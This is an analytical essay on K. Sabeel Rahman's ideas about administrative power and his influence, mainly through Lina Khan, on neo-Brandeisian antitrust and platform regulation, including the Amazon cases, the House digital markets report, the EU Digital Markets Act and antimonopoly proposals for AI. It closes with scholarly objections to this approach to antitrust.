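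There is little record of Rahman's own part. The April order says it follows the memorandum of 20 January 2021, which Robert Kuttner credits Rahman with crafting. Rahman had not yet started at OIRA on that date, so if Kuttner is right, he did that work before taking office. He left six months before OIRA finished the circular, and Revesz's review of the year doesn't mention him. He more likely influenced a December 2022 report on cutting the paperwork that keeps people from claiming benefits. OIRA published it when Rahman was probably doing the administrator's job, and he returns to the subject in his later writing.

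Little of the April order's programme survived the change of government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*, and on 31 January he directed the budget office to withdraw the new circular and restore the 2003 version. White House review and cost-benefit analysis continued without the reforms meant to improve them.

### Which state powers to build

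Rahman's posts for the LPE blog since leaving government apply the idea of domination to the state, as his first book had begun to do. The earliest came out between June and November 2024, after the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *After Chevron*, Rahman calls this and related decisions a judicial power grab. He argues that it favours large companies, which go to court often and can pay for it, and notes that the same Court was far more lenient about surveillance and Trump's travel ban. His answer, which he calls mission and machinery, is that agencies should have the authority to restrain private power and be able to deliver benefits without endless forms. But ending deference also weakens an agency that reads its statute generously in order to help an industry or to deport people, so the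 change is less one-sided than he suggests.

*Anti-Domination and the Future of Progressive Administration* followed around mid-2025, after Trump had returned to office. Rahman saw a government that was closing down some of its powers while enlarging others. It tried to fire large numbers of civil servants at agencies that protect workers and consumers, but it expanded immigration enforcement and used federal grants to pressure universities. It also shifted control of the agencies towards the president personally. Rahman calls this combination "reactionary administration" because he thinks its purpose is to undo earlier steps towards equality.

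Rahman argues that a better state should protect people from private domination, provide necessities such as healthcare and housing, and prevent domination by the state itself. He would therefore build on agencies like the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, while limiting or dismantling much of the immigration enforcement system and the power of welfare offices to cut off benefits as a punishment. One of his models is the desegregation of hospitals in the 1960s, when officials could both enforce civil rights law and offer hospitals federal money. In *The Next Progressive State* that autumn, he wrote that the federal government will need "both more power and less". *Anti-Domination and Administration* (Rahman 2025) makes the case at greater length.

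The sorting is harder than it looks, because on Rahman's definition even an unused power can dominate. The federal government used its funding to desegregate hospitals, and the Trump administration used it to threaten universities. A hostile president could also use a stronger FTC. Rahman seems aware of this risk, since he wants to give affected communities a say inside agencies and to move power from the White House to the agencies. That move would presumably shrink the role of his old office, though he doesn't discuss this.

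Congress was largely missing from this plan. The legal scholar Beau Baumann argued on the blog that LPE needed a view about who should hold state power, and that it should be the legislature. Critical Legal Thinking's *Left and Right Strategies of Legislative Supremacy in Great Britain* (2026) traces Baumann's post to an earlier essay by Rahman in *Dissent*. In the LPE Project's *Of LPE and Legislative Supremacy*, another contributor remarked that it was "not clear where the legislature is" in Rahman's account.

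In *Taking Legislative Primacy Seriously*, a reply published in the spring of 2026, Rahman accepts that Congress should come first in a healthy democracy but adds three qualifications. Concentrated wealth helped weaken Congress, so reformers will need presidential power as well as legislation to deal with that wealth. Agencies will always have to fill in the details of laws, and they can involve the public in ways that elections can't. Congress also needs reform, with more staff and perhaps proportional representation. The first qualification is risky because it relies on the next friendly president using powers that Rahman wants later presidents to lose. In *Against Legislative Primacy*, Sandhu rejects Baumann's proposal altogether and is surprised that a call for LPE to decide who should rule was not a warning about rule by the rich.

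### Objections to LPE

The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre in the tradition that LPE attacks, objects that LPE has no coherent theory and ignores evidence. The objection about theory is largely fair. At a recent LPE conference the organisers asked Rahman, Kapczynski and four others whether the movement had a method, and the LPE Project published their answers, each at most two sentences long. The 2020 article describes its proposals as an invitation and does not claim to be a finished theory. That is reasonable for a young movement, but it makes LPE hard to prove wrong. So does the article's admission that everything in it has counterexamples, many of which its authors say they already have in mind.

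The charge about evidence is too broad. Britton-Purdy and colleagues cite studies of rising market concentration, of wages after hospital mergers, and of how closely American policy follows the wishes of the rich. They have much less evidence that legal ideas caused these trends. Markets might have become more concentrated for technological reasons, for example, even if law schools had never taken up efficiency.

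A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues that LPE misdescribes law and economics. The 2020 article anticipates part of this criticism, conceding that few scholars now defend wealth maximisation as a moral theory. It says they fall back on it in practice because money is the easiest thing to measure, which is a fair description of much cost-benefit analysis. But people who care about the poor may favour leaving redistribution to the tax system because they think this is the best way to help them. The 2023 circular is also awkward for LPE, since it used an economist's method to take inequality into account.

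An article on the "modalities of power" criticizes LPE for never explaining how economic power becomes political power. This gap matters a great deal for Rahman, who shares Brandeis's belief that economic power does become political power. The 2020 article had already listed the problem as a question for future research and suggested studying campaign spending, media ownership and the decline of unions. Rahman comes closest to an answer in his post *After Chevron*. He suggests that companies prefer to fight regulation in court because the arguments are technical and few voters follow them, so a company can win there on a policy that would be unpopular in an election. Rahman does not test this in the post, but researchers could do so by checking who brings such cases and who wins them.

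## How the ideas entered antitrust and technology policy

### A joint chapter and later citations

Rahman's closest link to the neo-Brandeisians is a chapter on competition policy that he wrote with Lina Khan while she was at Yale Law School and both belonged to the think tank New America. It appeared in the Roosevelt Institute's *Untamed* (2016), a set of economic proposals for the next president. Rahman and Khan wanted stricter antitrust enforcement and, for the big internet platforms, utility regulation as well. They combined the two approaches before Khan's article on Amazon or Rahman's *The New Utilities* came out.

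Much of the chapter concerns the merger guidelines, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explain how they judge mergers. The first guidelines, from 1968, looked mainly at market structure, roughly the number and size of firms in a market. In 1982 the Reagan administration made short-term effects on price and output the main test. Rahman and Khan pointed out that the executive branch had made this change alone, so a later president could reverse it without Congress. Khan later became chair of the FTC, and in December 2023 the two agencies issued new guidelines that lowered the level of concentration at which they presume a merger is harmful. Many other people had also asked for tougher guidelines, so the chapter shows that Khan and Rahman held this view early, but not that she got it from him.

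Khan has also cited Rahman several times. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), she wrote that applying parts of utility regulation to Amazon was "worth considering" and cited his Boston Review essay *From Railroad to Uber* and a January 2016 talk in a footnote. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), she cited *The New Utilities* on whether platforms are infrastructure and *Democracy Against Domination* as an example of neo-Brandeisian thinking. She cited *Democracy Against Domination* again in *The End of Antitrust History Revisited*, her 2020 review of Tim Wu's book, in a long footnote of works that broke with the antitrust consensus.

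The Amazon footnote is the most telling of these, because it comes just where Khan proposes treating the company as a utility. The long footnote in the 2020 review shows only that she counted Rahman as an ally. In the Amazon article's acknowledgements, she thanks Barry Lynn, a critic of monopoly, for introducing her to the issues and David Singh Grewal, later one of Rahman's co-authors, for encouraging the project, but she doesn't mention Rahman.

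By 2019 Rahman and Khan had many colleagues in common. Khan thanked Rahman, Wu, Ganesh Sitaraman, Amy Kapczynski and more than forty others for comments on the separation article. She had presented the work at Brooklyn, where Rahman taught, and at a Vanderbilt roundtable on "The New Infrastructure". The LPE Project gave some of them another place to meet. So much contact makes it hard to say who first had a particular idea.

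### Khan's case against Amazon

Khan's article was about Amazon, which seemed not to violate antitrust law because it kept prices low. She argued that low prices could be part of the problem.

Predatory pricing means selling below cost until competitors give up, and then raising prices. Khan's article describes how Standard Oil cut prices where it had rivals and paid for this with monopoly prices where it had none. Since the early 1990s, courts have required proof that the predator could recoup its losses later. Chicago School scholars thought recoupment so unlikely that a sensible firm would rarely try predatory pricing.

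Khan replied that this didn't describe Amazon. The company lost money in each of its first seven years, yet investors kept buying the shares, which at one point traded at over 900 times earnings. A firm with patient investors can wait a long time to recoup its losses, and can do so in another part of its business. A platform might sell nappies at a loss until a specialist shop closes, then five years later raise the fees it charges sellers of kitchenware. A court that looked only at the price of nappies would find nothing wrong. Khan therefore proposed that courts presume predation when a dominant platform prices below cost, and let the company offer a business justification. She suggested that a platform might count as dominant with about 40 percent of a market, measured locally where that makes sense.

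Khan's other complaint was that Amazon competes with the sellers who depend on it and can see their sales data. Her stricter remedy would ban a dominant platform from entering any market it hosts. She described this as a version of Wu's "Separations Principle" for information industries, and compared it to banking law, which generally keeps banks out of other kinds of business. A bank that owned a steelmaker would have reason to refuse loans to other steelmakers.

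At the end she wrote that the law could either try to keep platform markets competitive or accept that a few firms will dominate them and regulate those firms. Among the traditional tools of utility regulation, she favored a duty not to discriminate between sellers but was doubtful about setting Amazon's prices. A commission normally allows a utility a fair return on its investment, and Amazon had invested in so many things, often while selling at a loss, that it would be hard to say what the return should be. She concluded that stronger antitrust was probably more feasible in the short run, which left Rahman's approach, utility regulation, as the article's second choice.

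### Structural separation

The 2019 article developed the ban into a general theory of structural separation. A separation rule bars a firm from a line of business or requires it to run that business through a separate affiliate. Khan called structural separation "common carriage's forgotten cousin". It stops a railroad from owning a mine, so the railroad has less reason to turn away other mines' coal. American law had applied such rules to railroads, banks, television networks and telephone companies.

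This is very close to Rahman's firewall, and both writers use Amazon as an example. But Khan worked out the history and purposes in much more detail. She found that, besides removing conflicts of interest, lawmakers had wanted to stop firms from using protected profits to enter new markets, keep trouble in one business from spreading to another, and have rules that officials could enforce. She also noted that the line between structural remedies and rules about conduct is blurry, much as Kevin Carty said of Rahman's book. Someone still has to define a platform and decide where it ends and the commerce on it begins.

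Khan and Rahman differ more in how they describe platforms' power. In an essay adapted for the website ProMarket, Khan identified gatekeeper power, leveraging power and information exploitation power. Rahman also lists gatekeeping, but his other two categories are transmission and scoring. Leveraging means using a strong position in one business to help another. In 2016, for instance, Spotify complained that Apple had kept a version of Spotify's app out of the App Store while promoting Apple Music. Information exploitation means learning from the businesses that use a platform and then competing with them. Facebook had technology that showed which rival apps were doing well, and Khan says it would often offer to buy such a company or else copy its product.

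Both of these concern firms that compete with the platform's owner, while Rahman's scoring power does not. Equifax, for example, doesn't compete with the people whose credit it rates, so Khan's list would largely leave out the harm it can do to them. Her list is better suited to an antitrust case, but his covers more of the people a company can dominate.

### Break up or regulate?

Brandeis wanted to disperse economic power, whereas utility law leaves it in place. *Antitrust's Unconventional Politics*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, describes Brandeis as favouring "regulated competition" over "regulated monopoly". In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Wu says that these views took shape when Brandeis fought J. P. Morgan's attempt to combine some 336 firms, including Boston's railroad, into one transport monopoly in the Northeast. Railroads are the standard example of a utility, so Brandeis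 evidently didn't think that being infrastructure was enough to justify a monopoly.

In *The American Prospect* in 2016, Rahman gave a softer account of Brandeis, saying that he and the other reformers were "not anti-bigness" and would accept some monopolies under close regulation. Two years later, in *The New Octopus*, Rahman explained why Brandeis preferred smaller firms to closely watched giants. Both accounts could be right, since Brandeis could have generally preferred smaller firms but allowed exceptions. Still, the 2016 version makes Brandeis sound more like Rahman than he probably was.

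Rahman himself favors different remedies for different industries. He would break up the largest banks, because a smaller bank could fail without bringing down the economy. He would regulate internet providers, because most households have few to choose from and a second cable network would be wasteful. For platforms he wanted both kinds of remedy, and in 2016 he counted firewalls as part of antitrust. More generally, he wrote in *Monopoly Men* that the problem was "not just raw 'bigness'" but private control over infrastructure.

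Wu is closer to Brandeis and wants economic power decentralised. But he also coined the term "network neutrality", a policy that leaves internet providers as big as they were. Sitaraman is the most comfortable with scale. Besides the casebook, he has written a book with the Yale law professor Anne Alstott in favour of public options. Khan leans towards breaking firms up, but in her review of Wu she wrote that antimonopoly policy does not "categorically require promoting competition or decentralization".

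McNish (2026) says that neo-Brandeisians and people who think existing antitrust doctrine is enough both look to competition rather than regulated monopoly for solutions. That fits most of the bills Congress has considered, but it is too strong a description of Khan, who devoted a section of her Amazon article to regulated monopoly.

The disagreement has practical consequences because, as Khan noted, a utility regime aims to eliminate competition. If Congress made Amazon's marketplace a regulated monopoly, it would commit itself to having one such marketplace. The Open Markets Institute's *New Tools to Promote Competition* warns that antimonopoly policy has sometimes promoted consolidation. It points to the change of direction between Franklin Roosevelt's first New Deal, which let whole industries agree on codes of competition, and his second. An article on airlines in The Nation, which cites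 Rahman, instead suggested that utility rules might do more to curb monopoly than break-ups.

Structural separation is popular with both sides partly because it postpones this argument. Amazon's marketplace would stay whole, and Brandeis and the utility reformers might still disagree about whether it should then face three competitors or be regulated by a rate commission.

### The House investigation

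Khan took these ideas to Congress as counsel to the House antitrust subcommittee when it investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The subcommittee's staff published their report in October 2020, after collecting almost 1.3 million documents and 38 submissions from 60 antitrust experts.

The first two recommendations in the House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) are structural separation and rules against discrimination and self-preferencing (favouring one's own products). Others cover interoperability (letting competing services connect), mergers, the news industry, and the abuse of superior bargaining power. The foreword quotes Brandeis on the choice between democracy and concentrated wealth. It also describes the companies investigated as controlling "the infrastructure of the digital age" and carrying out private regulation "unaccountable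 to anyone but themselves".

The staff need not have taken those phrases from Rahman, though they resemble his writing, because Khan had been writing in similar terms since 2016. Rahman isn't among the experts named in the list of submissions on the House Judiciary Committee's *Digital Markets Investigation* page. The list includes Wu, Zephyr Teachout and Sanjukta Paul, as well as opponents such as Joshua Wright. Rahman may have signed one of the two submissions from coalitions whose members aren't named, and the list doesn't show whether the report cites his work. The documented link between Rahman and the report is therefore Khan, who had written with him about the same remedies four years earlier.

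Congress did not enact the main recommendations. The best-known bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, failed to pass in 2022. It was a non-discrimination rule that would have prohibited large platforms from favouring their own products but would not have broken up the companies. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a House bill that would have forced some of them to give up conflicting businesses, also failed to pass.

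### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The European Union did pass such a law, the Digital Markets Act of 2022. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run very large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers. A company usually qualifies if it is large enough and has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers have had to follow the act's main rules since March 2024. They may not rank their own products above similar ones from other firms, or use a business customer's private data to compete with it. They must also offer fair terms of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks.

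The act resembles utility regulation in some ways. Its duties apply in advance to a known list of firms, the European Commission doesn't have to prove each time that consumers were harmed, and fair access is a duty long imposed on carriers. But the act doesn't set prices as a utility commission does, and it isn't meant to make monopoly permanent, since one of its stated aims is to keep these markets contestable. It also regulates the conflict of interest that Khan would remove, so Amazon can keep selling in its own European marketplace as long as it follows the rules.

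The act resembles Rahman's public obligations, but its European origins explain it well enough. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. At least some of the influence went from Europe to America. When Khan wrote that dominant platforms "function as regulators", she was quoting a 2019 report for the Commission, and Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, sent a submission to the House investigation.

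### Proposals for AI

Sitaraman and the Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania have made the fullest case for applying these tools to AI, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They treat AI as a stack of businesses, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models, and applications. A few companies dominate some layers, and some companies operate in several. A cloud company that also sells its own model has a reason to give rival model-makers worse service, just as a railroad that owns a mine has a reason to give rival mines worse service. Their remedies include separation between layers, duties to serve customers equally, and public computing facilities.

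Rahman doesn't seem to have published a comparable proposal. The closest he comes is his concern with algorithms, which goes back at least to his American Prospect article. There he warned that platforms could charge people different prices based on their apparent income, race or neighbourhood, and could secretly change the information they see. His later idea of scoring power would apply fairly naturally to an AI system that rates borrowers or job applicants.

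AI models are less clearly infrastructure in Rahman's sense. Training one is very expensive, which creates economies of scale, and more and more work depends on them. But a business that can switch to another company's model in an afternoon isn't very vulnerable. The argument looks stronger for cloud computing and advanced chips, which have fewer suppliers and are harder to switch.

### The platform cases in court

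In the United States the courts have had more effect than Congress, and they have been reluctant to break companies up. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he restricted the company's exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Another judge had ruled in April 2025 that Google illegally monopolised two markets in advertising technology, and the Justice Department asked her to make the company sell its ad exchange. The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025 because the judge found that the company, which now competes with TikTok and YouTube, no longer had a monopoly. The agency appealed in January 2026. Its case against Amazon, filed in 2023 under Khan, was due for trial in February 2027. The Justice Department's case against Apple survived a motion to dismiss in June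 2025.

The search remedy is closer to utility law than to Brandeis, because Google keeps its size but must give competitors access to something they can't easily build. In the Meta case, the FTC had difficulty before the remedy stage. It first had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in a defined market, and a market that includes TikTok is very different from one limited to sites for keeping up with friends. A law like Europe's, which names the firms it covers in advance, doesn't require that proof.

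### Objections to neo-Brandeisian antitrust

Herbert Hovenkamp, one of the most prominent American antitrust scholars, rejects the idea that antitrust should target firms for being big. In *Antitrust Populism* (2026), he argues that the Supreme Court has described the aims of antitrust in terms of price, output and quality more than 70 times since 1911, and has repeatedly said that mere size is no offence. Some industries need large firms. Aircraft makers, for example, are bigger than French restaurants because aircraft are cheaper to make on a large scale, and they can reach that size without cheating. He argues that breaking up efficient firms would raise prices and reduce output, and that workers would lose too, because producing less takes fewer people.

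Khan reads the history differently, stressing what Congress did after 1911, including a 1936 law meant to stop big chains from extracting discounts that small shops couldn't get. Hovenkamp's account is stronger on what the Court has said, and Khan's on what Congress sometimes wanted, but the history alone can't settle what antitrust should do now.

Hovenkamp's objection about bigness applies more to Wu than to Rahman, who says that size is not the main problem and would often leave large firms intact. Hovenkamp also says that people who want antitrust to attack "corporate power" have not explained how to measure it or when there is too much, which is harder for Rahman to answer. Rahman's definition of domination gives no measure either, and his test for infrastructure helps only with firms that qualify.

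Hovenkamp also finds very little evidence that large firms or concentrated industries have more political influence. Trade associations seem to matter more, and small firms often dominate them, as in state car dealer associations. Khan had listed cases in which Amazon, Google and Uber influenced regulation, but these don't show that big firms do this more successfully than an association of small ones. If Hovenkamp is right, breaking up a company might only create several members for a new trade association. This weakens Brandeis's claim that economic power easily becomes political power. It has less effect on Rahman's point that a platform already rules the sellers who depend on it, since that would be true even if the company never lobbied.

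Thomas Lambert and Tate Cooper, in *Neo-Brandeisianism's Democracy Paradox*, argue that the programme would itself harm democratic functioning. It could do so, for example, by giving officials broad discretion. An official who may consider wages, small business, local ownership and political influence can find a reason to block or approve almost any merger, and a president could use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Rahman and Khan anticipated a similar objection in their 2016 chapter. They answered that regulators balance several goals all the time, and they also wanted simple rules that ban certain practices outright. But the same chapter calls for a very open-ended "citizen interest" standard in merger review.

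In *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?*, Sandeep Vaheesan replies to the wider charge that reformers are bringing politics into a technical subject. He complains that defenders of current doctrine hardly admit that its goals are contested. He argues that antitrust is political under any standard, because someone has to decide whether it protects only consumers or also workers, small businesses and citizens. He is right, but some standards leave officials more freedom than others. A court can check a claim about prices more easily than a claim about the health of democracy. Structural separation is the neo-Brandeisian proposal least open to this criticism, because once Congress has said which firms it covers, officials have fairly little left to decide.
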